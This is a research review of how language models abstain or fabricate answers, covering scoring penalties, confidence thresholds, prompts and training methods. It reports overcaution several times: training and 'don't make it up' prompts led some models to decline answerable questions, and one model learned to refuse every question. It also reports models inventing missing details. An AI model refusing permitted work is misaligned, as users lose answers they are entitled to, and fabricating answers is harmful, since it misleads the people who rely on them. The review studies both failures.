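GPT-5 and Grok 4 clearly abstained more when wrong answers carried a penalty. Claude already abstained often, and the lower bound doesn't show whether it changed. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at t = 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right.

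The same experiment tested a method in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The percentages below come from the version with no stated rule.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, two must agree | Wrong, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
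| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. All four models would therefore rank lower with the check on a benchmark that counts only right answers. With open rubrics, the check improved the scores at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, abstaining made no sense, so the model chose the better of its first and second answers instead.

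### When the stated threshold makes no difference

In other tests, models responded much less to the stakes. Wang and colleagues told models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made a negligible difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found the same result in 11 leading models with penalties from 1 to 100. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention rose with the confidence threshold for answering, although the model's own confidence had about one and a half times as much effect as the threshold.

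The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. SimpleQA covers isolated facts, while the tests with almost no abstention included mathematics and difficult science, and a model that has just worked through a long solution may be less likely to discard it. The prompts also differ in wording. Some state the threshold for abstaining, while others state a penalty and leave the model to work out the threshold. But Kalai and colleagues got similar performance in a small check that used penalties instead of thresholds, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

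Moon separated the effects of the threshold and of offering abstention as a reply. The main test used 12 versions of small open models and Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half the prompts added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

| Stated threshold | Abstention, original wording | Abstention, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
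| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, while raising the threshold had almost no effect. With the extra line, abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. With the original wording it had plenty of room, but it still fell slightly when the threshold was raised. In four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

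These models answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer, so an abstention rate of 91% means they abstained on many questions they could have got right. They did so because of how the prompt described the options. Many tests of "not found" replies use similar instructions, which could inflate their rates of correct abstention.

### Letting a program apply the threshold

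If a model doesn't apply the threshold itself, a separate program can replace its answer with an abstention when its confidence is too low. Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, it improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to just below zero on a normalized scale. But none of the ten scored above zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was still too high.

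Moon instead asked each model whether its own answer was correct and read the probabilities of the two possible replies. The program used questions with known answers to convert these probabilities into estimated chances of being right. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the models decided for themselves, with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% but got 82% of those right. The program scored higher because it gave many more right answers. At 0.75, the two methods did about equally well.

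The program's advantage depended on having similar questions for calibration. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA's trivia questions and applied it to another set, PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. The same could happen with documents. If accuracy falls on long contracts but confidence stays the same, a threshold that works for short contracts will let through too many errors on long ones.

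### Does confidence fall when retrieval fails?

All the threshold tests so far use questions that a model must answer from memory or by reasoning. For questions about a document, a threshold helps only if the model's confidence falls when it misses the answer, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) kept the evidence in the context and added irrelevant text. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that required combining several facts, but much less when one passage held the answer. The study did not analyse confidence. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) asks a model for its confidence at every step of long-document tasks, so the necessary data can be collected.

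Indirect evidence suggests that a model's uncertainty carries some information about retrieval. *UT-ACA* (2026) uses a detector of the model's uncertainty to decide how much of a long context to use. After the researchers calibrated the detector on a small number of realistic tasks, the score on one set of long questions rose from 14.7 to 19.3, while the model used slightly less of the context. Both scores are low, however, and better text selection does not show that the detector can reliably warn when the answer is missing.

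The commit-abstain margin was also lower, on average, when the necessary document was absent. None of these studies shows whether confidence falls in the same way when the answer is present but the model has not reached it.

A model's confidence is probably a better signal to stop when the model finds nothing than when it finds the wrong item. If it finds nothing, no invented passphrase should be much more likely than another, so token probabilities should be low and repeated answers should differ. If it finds the wrong lease, it may copy the rent with high probability every time. GPT-4o's errors in the secret-code experiment all repeated decoys from the text, which fits the case where the model finds the wrong item. If so, padding would lower confidence more reliably than distractors would, even if both caused the same number of errors.

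A test could ask the same questions with the answer present, absent or surrounded by distractors, at several document lengths, and record all three kinds of confidence. It would need to report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If a model reported 90% confidence throughout while its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30, and a 75% confidence threshold would catch none of the additional errors.

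### The most accurate memory system rarely abstains

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested assistants with long-term memory, though it measured their replies and not their confidence. A program generated facts about fictional users, and a language model then wrote them into chats and emails, so the correct answers existed before the text did, as in Roig's method. The same Claude Haiku model answered the questions throughout, but different memory systems chose what to put in its context.

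The most accurate memory system over nine weeks of history combined a full store of past records with a short summary that a language model kept up to date. The least accurate used vector search, which returns the stored notes closest in meaning to the question. Each produced 972 replies.

| | Layered memory | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 840 | 709 |
| Specific wrong answer | 124 | 165 |
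| Mistaken abstention | 8 | 98 |
| Specific wrong answers, share of errors | 93.9% | 62.7% |
| Specific wrong answers, share of all replies | 12.8% | 17.0% |

The layered system gave fewer specific wrong answers, but they made up a larger share of its errors because abstentions fell more. It had 90 fewer abstentions and 41 fewer specific wrong answers, which halved its total errors, so the two percentages have different denominators.

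A specific answer is still more likely to be right if it comes from the layered system. If every right reply counts as an answer, 87% of the layered system's answers were right, compared with 81% for vector search. But it abstained on only 8 of the 132 questions it failed, so users get almost no warning when it is wrong.

The same model answered in both cases, so its general willingness to abstain can't explain the difference. The memory systems gave it different material. Perhaps the layered system nearly always supplied something close to the answer, while vector search more often returned obviously irrelevant notes. The models Joren and colleagues tested also abstained less when given retrieved passages.

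Some of the 124 wrong answers may not have been fabrications in the sense used here. Even the best method of writing notes damaged about 15% of the facts, for example by changing a date or attributing a fact to the wrong person. A model that repeats a wrong date from a note has some reason to be confident, so a threshold on its confidence would not catch the error.

The claim that the most accurate system fabricated least overall also depends on the judge. Spencer had a second, stricter language model grade the replies again. Under its grading, specific wrong answers made up about 23% to 24% of replies for all four memory systems. They still made up a larger share of errors for the layered system (85.4%) than for vector search (62.5%). The finding that the layered system's errors are more often specific wrong answers is therefore firmer than the finding that it gives fewer of them overall.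 Spencer designed the layered system and released it as software, which is another reason to prefer the result that both judges support.

### Would better scoring change what models do?

The math behind the penalty rule is sound, but the claim that accuracy scores cause fabrication is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model on ordinary benchmarks and another on penalized ones. Their experiment shows that a method for reducing errors can raise a model's score under one scoring rule and lower it under another, but not that developers would adopt the method if benchmarks changed.

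Many models tested by Moon and by Wang and colleagues did not adjust to the stated penalties. This is roughly what one would expect from models that developers had selected for accuracy, so it does not clearly refute the account. Kalai and colleagues want developers to optimize for the new scores over successive models. Testing whether today's models follow a stated threshold when asked does not show whether training could make them do so.

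GPT-5-mini is a better counterexample. OpenAI released it although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA when no rule was stated. Developers can evidently accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors, so benchmark scores don't fully determine what they do. The incentive may still have some influence, particularly on smaller developers who depend on leaderboards to attract attention.

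A public test that penalizes errors already exists. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the Omniscience Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but scored only 20 on the index, so the penalty does change the ranking. The rise in the top score doesn't prove that the penalty changed the models' behaviour, because a model can also raise its score by answering more questions correctly.

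Some testers ask for guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a prompt that tells models they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. This is compatible with the proposal, since the rule is explicit and the tester wants to know how much the model can recall. But the resulting accuracy shouldn't be used to predict how the model will behave when someone relies on its answer.

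Users may also prefer a model that answers. Someone who asks what an obscure acronym stands for may find a plausible guess more useful than "I don't know", and WildBench's grading instructions reflect a similar preference. Commercial pressure could therefore favour guessing even if every benchmark penalized it. Kalai and colleagues reply that the harm an error does depends on the situation, and a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that follows stated rules perfectly would have to estimate the stakes in most conversations.

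Scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also leaves out useful replies in between. For example, a model could say it couldn't find the rent for the lease in question but found one for a similarly named tenant. That gives the user something to check without presenting the wrong figure as the answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are too simple for hedged replies such as "I would guess".

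Finally, only part of their account applies to questions about documents. Their proof that initial training on text creates a statistical pressure to produce false facts concerns facts a model has to remember, not ones it can read in a supplied document, such as the rent in a lease. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before later training. Their argument about scoring applies to documents more easily. A document benchmark that gives zero to both "not found" and an invented rent also rewards guessing, and the needle-in-a-haystack test is usually scored this way.

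## Teaching a model to abstain when the evidence is gone

The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to ask it to. Many companies add a line such as "don't make it up" to their assistants' instructions, but this can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Training can teach a model to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, though so far this works best when much of the evidence is gone.

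### What "don't make it up" costs

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's fiction and gave four models 30-question quizzes on the text. The questions covered stated facts, inferences, and things the text never mentions. The standard prompt told the model to infer an answer if the text did not state one. A second version also told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither stated nor implied, and ended with "Don't make it up."

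The table gives the results at each model's maximum text length.

| Model | Stated facts found, standard | Stated facts found, with warning | Absent facts handled correctly, standard | Absent facts handled correctly, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

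The warning changed little for three of the models. For GPT-5 mini, it raised the score on absent facts by 17 points and lowered the score on stated facts by 17, as if the model had become more willing to decline every question. Averaged over all text lengths, the gain was 16 points and the loss only 6. A developer who tested the warning only on short documents would therefore underestimate how much it lowers the score on stated facts in long ones.

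Each of these full-length figures comes from ten quizzes. In another test, the researchers clustered the facts near the middle of a full-length text, and GPT-5 mini, given the warning, found none of them. But that test used only one quiz per arrangement, and the model answered all 30 questions in one reply, so a single tendency to decline could explain every zero.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* measured the same trade-off in three small models, given five passages per question. The reply form always had a field for "answer" or "abstain". The basic prompt told the model to use only the passages, and a second added a rule to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. A third asked the model to reason about whether the passages were sufficient before deciding.

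| | Basic prompt | Rule to abstain | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, evidence missing | 6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Answered, evidence misleading | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Answered, evidence complete | 91.7% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| False "not found", evidence diluted | 2.2% | 8.7% | 11.5% |

When the evidence was missing, the models rarely answered even without the rule, probably because the form already let them abstain. The rule removed most of the remaining errors, but it also lowered the share of questions the models answered when the evidence was complete by 12 percentage points. Of the 378 answers they withdrew, about 205 had been wrong and 173 right. The last row covers only questions that a model could answer correctly from complete evidence. When the researchers replaced two of the five passages with distractors, the rule roughly quadrupled the number of false "not found" responses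 to these questions.

The rule helped much less with misleading passages, because a passage that names the wrong singer of a song still contains enough information to give an answer. The study also tested having the model answer each question with and without the passages and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut the share of questions answered when the passages were misleading to 13.3%, but the models then answered only a third of the questions with complete evidence.

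### Labelling what a compressor left behind

An instruction to abstain when unsure is the same for every question, but training can pair similar texts with opposite replies. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari trained a model this way on compressed text. When asked who founded the distributor of *UHF*, the model should answer "Mike Medavoy" if the compressed text still contains his name. If the name is gone, it should decline to answer rather than name Kevin Smith.

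To produce thousands of such examples, they needed an automatic rule for deciding whether the evidence had survived. Each question depends on two short phrases, which here are the names of the distributor and its founder. For each phrase, the program calculates

survival = tokens of the phrase that the compressor kept / all tokens of the phrase

It then takes the lower of the two results, because losing either phrase breaks the chain. The percentages below are invented to show how the rule works.

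| Distributor's name kept | Founder's name kept | Lower figure | Reply the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | "Mike Medavoy" |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | A fixed refusal |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | A fixed refusal |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | None, example left out |

The model learns to answer if the lower figure is at least 80% and to refuse if it is below 30%. The researchers discard the cases in between because the right reply is unclear.

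The phrases have to be short. In a trial that used whole paragraphs of about 100 tokens instead, a compressor that kept half the text kept roughly half of every paragraph, so all 50 examples fell into the middle range and none could be used for training.

Training minimizes a loss with one part for each kind of example:

loss = −(sum of ln P(right answer) over examples with the evidence) − (sum of ln P(refusal) over examples without it)

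P is the probability that the model gives to the desired reply after reading the surviving text and the question. If a model gave the refusal a 99% probability every time, its loss would be only 0.01 on each example without the evidence, but at least 4.6 on each example with it. A model that always answered would instead have a high loss on the examples without the evidence. The researchers did not test training with only one part of the loss, so the benefit of using both parts is a reasonable inference from the formula rather than a measured result.

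The researchers left Qwen2.5 7B unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's behaviour. The adapter has 10.1 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model's total, and was trained on about 2,600 examples.

### From 232 fabrications to 7

The researchers tested the adapter on 463 examples in which the compressor had kept between 5% and 80% of the text. On the 366 examples with missing evidence, the original model fabricated 232 answers, and the model with the adapter fabricated 7. Correct answers to the 97 answerable questions rose from 47 to 54, so the adapter was not simply making the model decline every question. Repeating the whole procedure with Llama 3.1 8B reduced fabrications from 228 to 10.

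The adapter also worked better than instructing the model to decline when the evidence was insufficient. With 80% of the text left, the instruction made the model decline 49% to 51% of the answerable questions, depending on the compressor. With a version of the adapter trained on the output of three compressors, the model declined 6% to 10%. With half of the text left, the adapter's overall advantage over the instruction was small enough to be due to chance.

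However, most of the missing-evidence examples were easy to recognize. In 274 of the 366, the compressor had deleted at least 80% of the text, so a model could learn to abstain whenever most of the text was missing, without checking for any particular fact.

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari report that a crude rule that never reads the text handles 93% of the examples correctly, compared with 84% to 86% for versions of the adapter. The rule answers if the compressor kept 80% of the text and abstains if it kept less.

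The rule's 93% score is too generous because it counts all 69 answerable questions at 80% retention as successes, when the rule only decides whether to answer and a model must still answer correctly. The original model answered 36 of the 69 correctly. With those answers, the rule would score about 86%, level with the adapter. Since a rule can still match the adapter's score without reading anything, that score is a poor measure of whether the adapter detects missing evidence.

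### Does the adapter notice the missing fact?

In more direct tests, the researchers changed which tokens survived but kept the number the same. For 22 answerable questions, they gave the model either the half of the text that the compressor ranked most important or the half it ranked least important. The model answered 14 questions correctly with the more important half and declined all 22 with the other, so length cannot explain the difference.

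The less important half may have lacked much of the relevant material as well as the necessary names. In a second, more precise test, the researchers took 97 answerable examples, deleted the necessary phrases and restored the same number of other tokens at random. The model's abstention rate rose from 16.5% to 56.7%, so it was sensitive to the loss of those phrases, but it still answered in 43% of cases without them.

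A third test cut every text to 500 tokens. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 62% to 15%, but the cut could also have removed evidence, so this test does not separate the effect of length from the effect of missing evidence.

The adapter does worst when almost everything is retained except the fact needed to answer. Only four of the 463 examples had both 80% retention and missing evidence. The model fabricated an answer in all four with the adapter and in three without it.

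Four examples are few, but a needle-in-a-haystack test showed the same weakness. The researchers used texts of up to 16,000 tokens, four times the longest in training. The table shows how often the model declined to answer at 16,000 tokens when the compressor had removed the needle.

| Share of text kept | Model declined |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% |
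| 80% | 0% |

The model seems to have learned to recognize badly damaged text, but only partly learned to check whether the fact it needs is there. A user would easily spot badly damaged text too. A long document missing only one name is more dangerous because it gives the user and the model little sign of a problem.

All of these tests gave the model the surviving tokens as an ordinary prompt. In actual use, the model would work from a compressed key-value cache, which is harder. With 80% of the cache left, an adapter trained directly on compressed caches raised the number of right answers to the 69 answerable questions from 1 to 22. The model with the adapter answered another 21 wrongly and apparently gave a false "not found" for the remaining 26.

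Training on several compressors also helped here. An adapter trained on caches from only one compressor gave wrong answers to 42 of the 69 questions, twice as many as the adapter trained on several.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari label an example by whether the text still contains the evidence, so the same question can call for an answer in one case and a refusal in another. The earlier *R-Tuning* (2023) labels questions by whether the model answers them correctly, and trains it to express uncertainty about those it gets wrong. The trained models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, were more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary models were on all the questions.

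This kind of training can make a model decline too much. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of the problem to similar questions with conflicting labels. Suppose a model can give one minor painter's birth date but not another's. The model represents the two questions in almost the same way, but the training target is a date for one and "I don't know" for the other, so it may learn to decline both.

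*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends the approach to questions with retrieved passages. In one of its methods, the right target depends on whether the model can answer using the passages, so the labels are more like those used for compressed text.

### A reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning does not need a fixed target for each question. The model writes several replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used these rewards:

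- Right answer: +1
- Abstention: 0
- Wrong answer: −1

Training compares each reply with the others the model wrote for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes a reply more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model writes two replies to a question, an abstention and a fabrication. If the grader only distinguished right from wrong, both would get a reward of −1. Neither would be better than average, so the model would learn nothing from them. If abstaining instead gets a reward of 0, the average is −0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the abstention and −1 for the fabrication.

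The same reward can also discourage abstention. If three replies to an easy question are right and a fourth abstains, the average reward is 0.75, so the abstention has a negative advantage. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right, without anyone labelling the questions in advance.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the context.

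| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward that separates abstentions from errors | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by about four points and halved the errors. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly.

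The results do not show which retrieved documents contained the answer, so in some of the 24% the model may have said "not found" when the answer was there. This is unlikely to be true of most of them, since the model also gave more right answers than before training.

### How a reward can teach constant refusal

The best reward for abstaining depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They always gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward for "I don't know".

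If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earns a, the model should answer only when p is above (1 + a)/2. This threshold follows from the same reasoning as the penalty threshold and gives the second column of the table.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite 2B right | Granite 2B wrong | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
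|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41% |

Granite received a reward of +0.3 each time it said "I don't know", and it learned to decline every question. It never fabricated an answer, but it was useless, even though the training had worked as designed.

Granite's accuracy helps explain the sudden change. Before training, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when it could not abstain, so an answer earned −0.06 on average. If a model with this accuracy cannot tell which of its answers are likely to be right, it does better by always answering when the reward for abstaining is −0.25, and by always abstaining when that reward is 0. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, so its answers earned 0.35 on average, slightly more than the highest reward for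 abstaining.

Granite could distinguish between questions to some extent. With a reward of 0, it still answered about a fifth of them and got roughly 70% of those right. The test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but a change from 7% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of +0.5 for abstaining, and their model abstained only 33.7% of the time. Its average accuracy was similar to Granite's, so accuracy alone does not determine whether a model collapses into refusal. Their model may have been better at telling its easy questions from its hard ones, perhaps because it could detect whether the retrieved documents were helpful. The training procedures and questions also differed.

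The opposite failure can occur when a model almost never abstains before training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes writes. Granite originally said "I don't know" on 0.03% of mathematics problems, and after training with a reward of −0.25, its abstention rate was zero.

Jha and colleagues dealt with this by first training the model on examples that contained "I don't know". In one version, they replaced the correct answer with that phrase for a random 30% of the medical questions. After reinforcement learning with the −0.25 reward, Granite abstained more often but had not learned which questions to abstain on. It abstained on 21% of the medical questions, and only 49% of its answers were right, compared with 48% before any training.

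In another version, they trained the model to answer with the phrase on questions it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. This made the model very sensitive to the reward on mathematics. When the reward was −0.5, it abstained on 44% of problems, and when the reward was 0, it abstained on 96%.

### Training a judge to prefer abstention

When no simple program can grade an answer, developers can train a reward model to score replies, then use those scores to train another model. If the reward model scores confident prose higher than an honest refusal, the training will push the other model toward confident prose.

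In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they assembled three contexts with the supporting passage among nine distractors and three with only distractors. They also excluded other passages from the same part of the source text, because those might have supplied the answer indirectly.

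Four language models wrote replies, and a fifth judged them. When the supporting passage was missing, the researchers preferred an abstention to any attempted answer. When it was present, they preferred an attempt, and then compared replies on support from the context, correctness and completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply.

Training on these pairs helped only a little at first. Ministral 8B picked the better reply in 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. One reason was that scoring replies by their total probability favors a short refusal over a long answer, whatever the context contains.

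The researchers rewrote refusals and worse replies to match good answers more closely in length and structure. After training on these pairs together with general ones, Ministral chose correctly 84.9% of the time, a gain of 25.6 points. Some of that gain might come from learning how the rewritten replies look.

The trained model also did better on two sets of questions about US law. Its accuracy rose by 16.2 points on state housing statutes and by 4.3 points on bar exam questions, although the second gain is well within the margin of error. The housing gain is less impressive than it seems, because the model chose "Yes" almost every time before training, and much of the improvement came from choosing "No" when that was correct. The model had to choose between answers in both sets, so neither tests whether its preference for abstaining carries over to US law.

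Franzone and colleagues tested only whether the reward model chose the better of two replies. They did not use it to train a model that writes legal answers, so its effect on fabrication is unknown.

### Why training on reasoning can reduce abstention

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. Nearly all of these problems have an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied how this training affects abstention, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight.

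On questions they should have declined to answer, two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were trained from. They did worse even on mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had removed essential information. They often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, a pattern that *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also reports.

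The reward is a more likely cause of the drop in abstention than the reasoning itself. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably right answers. Wei and colleagues' model also almost stopped abstaining when only right answers earned a reward. But Tülu 3's abstention on questions with missing context had already fallen sharply at an earlier stage, when it learned from example replies, perhaps because the examples included few questions with missing information.

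The problem has persisted in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models from six families and again found that they tended to abstain less well than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding the models for efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

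Not every reasoning model has this problem. In Lewis's tests with invented leases, reasoning made GPT-5.4 fabricate far less but made Qwen3.6 27B fabricate more. These results do not contradict AbstentionBench, which compares models before and after reasoning training, because Lewis switched reasoning on and off in finished models. A developer can train a model to reason and also reward it for abstaining, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

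### How far trained abstention transfers

GPT-5's training on impossible tasks seems to have helped much more with missing images than with the broader questions in AbstentionBench. The compression adapter also transferred best to cases similar to those it was trained on.

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari trained one version of the model on text compressed only by KVzip. When KVzip compressed the test examples, this version handled a share of them correctly that was 53 percentage points higher than the original model's. The gain was 49 points with a compressor that tends to keep the same tokens as KVzip, but only 21 points with SnapKV, which keeps a more different set. Training on text from three compressors, including SnapKV, raised the gain with SnapKV to 53 points.

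Training with random token deletions worked about as well on KVzip's output as training with all three compressors, and it transferred to SnapKV better than training with KVzip alone. Variety in which tokens are lost seems to matter more than copying one compressor exactly. However, the random deletions matched the original rates, so they added few examples of long texts missing only one fact. Removing only the phrase needed for the answer, as in the second deletion test, could produce such examples.

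Wei and colleagues' reward transferred well between sets of factual questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on CRAG, but on MuSiQue its wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9% and its right answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%. They then tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems where abstaining is rarely appropriate.

| Training on CRAG | Right on GSM8K | Abstained on GSM8K |
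|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 91.3% |
| Three-way reward | 84.6% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning taught the model to decline problems it could easily solve. On CRAG, the method looked like a modest improvement because the model made fewer errors and lost almost no right answers. A developer who tested only on questions like those in training would have missed the unnecessary refusals.

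These methods also do little to prepare a model for failing to find an answer that is in the context. A model could learn to detect the gap left when a compressor deletes the rent from a lease, but there is no such gap when the lease is intact and the model overlooks the rent on page 212. Training for that case would need labels based on the model's own searches. Developers could ask the model several times about facts in long documents, identify the facts it keeps missing, and train it to answer those questions with "I could not find it" rather than "It is not in the document".

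## How to check a statement that nothing was found

If a model's reply gives the rent as $2,400 and cites page 212 of the lease, the user can check that page. No single page can confirm a reply that no rent was found, so the user would have to read the whole lease, which is the work they wanted to avoid, or test the search that produced the reply.

### What a citation can confirm

In *Attribute or Abstain*, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) gave five models six kinds of tasks on long documents. The models had to cite the passages that supported their answers or say that the document had no answer. For three of the tasks, a separate program judged whether the passages supported the answers, and it agreed with human labels about 80% of the time. When a model abstained, there was no evidence to score, so the researchers compared the abstention with human labels, which a user with a new document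 does not have.

Citations are an imperfect check on answers too. The researchers read the 50 GPT-3.5 answers about scientific papers that had the weakest support. Many were correct, but for 46 of the 50, the cited passages were not enough to show that the answer was correct. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) mentions an audit of AI search engines that found full support for only 51.5% of cited statements. It adds that a passage can support a statement and still be the wrong source for the question, as last year's lease would be for a question about this year's rent.

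Software that can repair some bad citations cannot help check a statement that nothing was found, because that statement has no citation to repair. For example, the program in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) flags a doubtful citation, proposes another passage and moves the citation there only if a verifier accepts the new passage.

### Why "not found" means less in a long document

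Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions, and the answers to 300 are absent. The model responds "not found" to 90% of those 300. The figures below are illustrative and differ only in how often the model also responds "not found" when the answer is present.

| | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| "Not found", answer absent | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| "Not found", answer present | 14 of 700 (2%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
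| All "not found" replies | 284 | 445 |
| Share with the answer really absent | 95% | 61% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(absent given "not found") = 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × m)

where m is the share of present answers for which the model says "not found". The model's words are the same in both documents, but in the long one they are wrong about four times in ten if the user takes them to mean that the answer is absent.

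The result also depends on how likely the document was to contain the answer. If the answer is absent only 5% of the time, as might be true of the rent in a lease, the two figures fall to 70% and 16%.

Published tests rarely report m, the rate at which a model says "not found" when the answer is present. In Lewis's tests, for example, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning missed 7.9% of single-document facts at 200,000 tokens. If the answer was absent for 30% of questions, the model's "not found" would be right 84% of the time if all those misses were "Unknown" replies, and always right if none were.

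### Adding and removing the evidence

One way to measure m is to ask the same question about two versions of a document, with and without the answer.

| Answer included | Answer removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Not found" | The reply depends on the evidence |
| "Not found" | "Not found" | The model cannot reach the answer, or declines this question whatever the text |
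| Right answer | Same answer | The model remembers the answer, or the text still gives it elsewhere |

Researchers can also replace the answer instead of removing it. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, and measures how often a model's answers bypass the evidence. After one kind of training on original documents alone, the rate for Qwen3 4B was 35.8%. Training on the altered documents as well lowered it to 27.2%. *Twin Worlds* (2026) similarly tests whether a model's answers change consistently with the evidence, and uses the result to decide when the model should abstain.

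The results depend on what the researchers remove. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fact-checking models noticed some kinds of missing information more readily than others. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns that the way researchers construct cases with too little information can leave clues that something is missing. A shorter text is an obvious clue, so Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari kept the length the same in their deletion tests.

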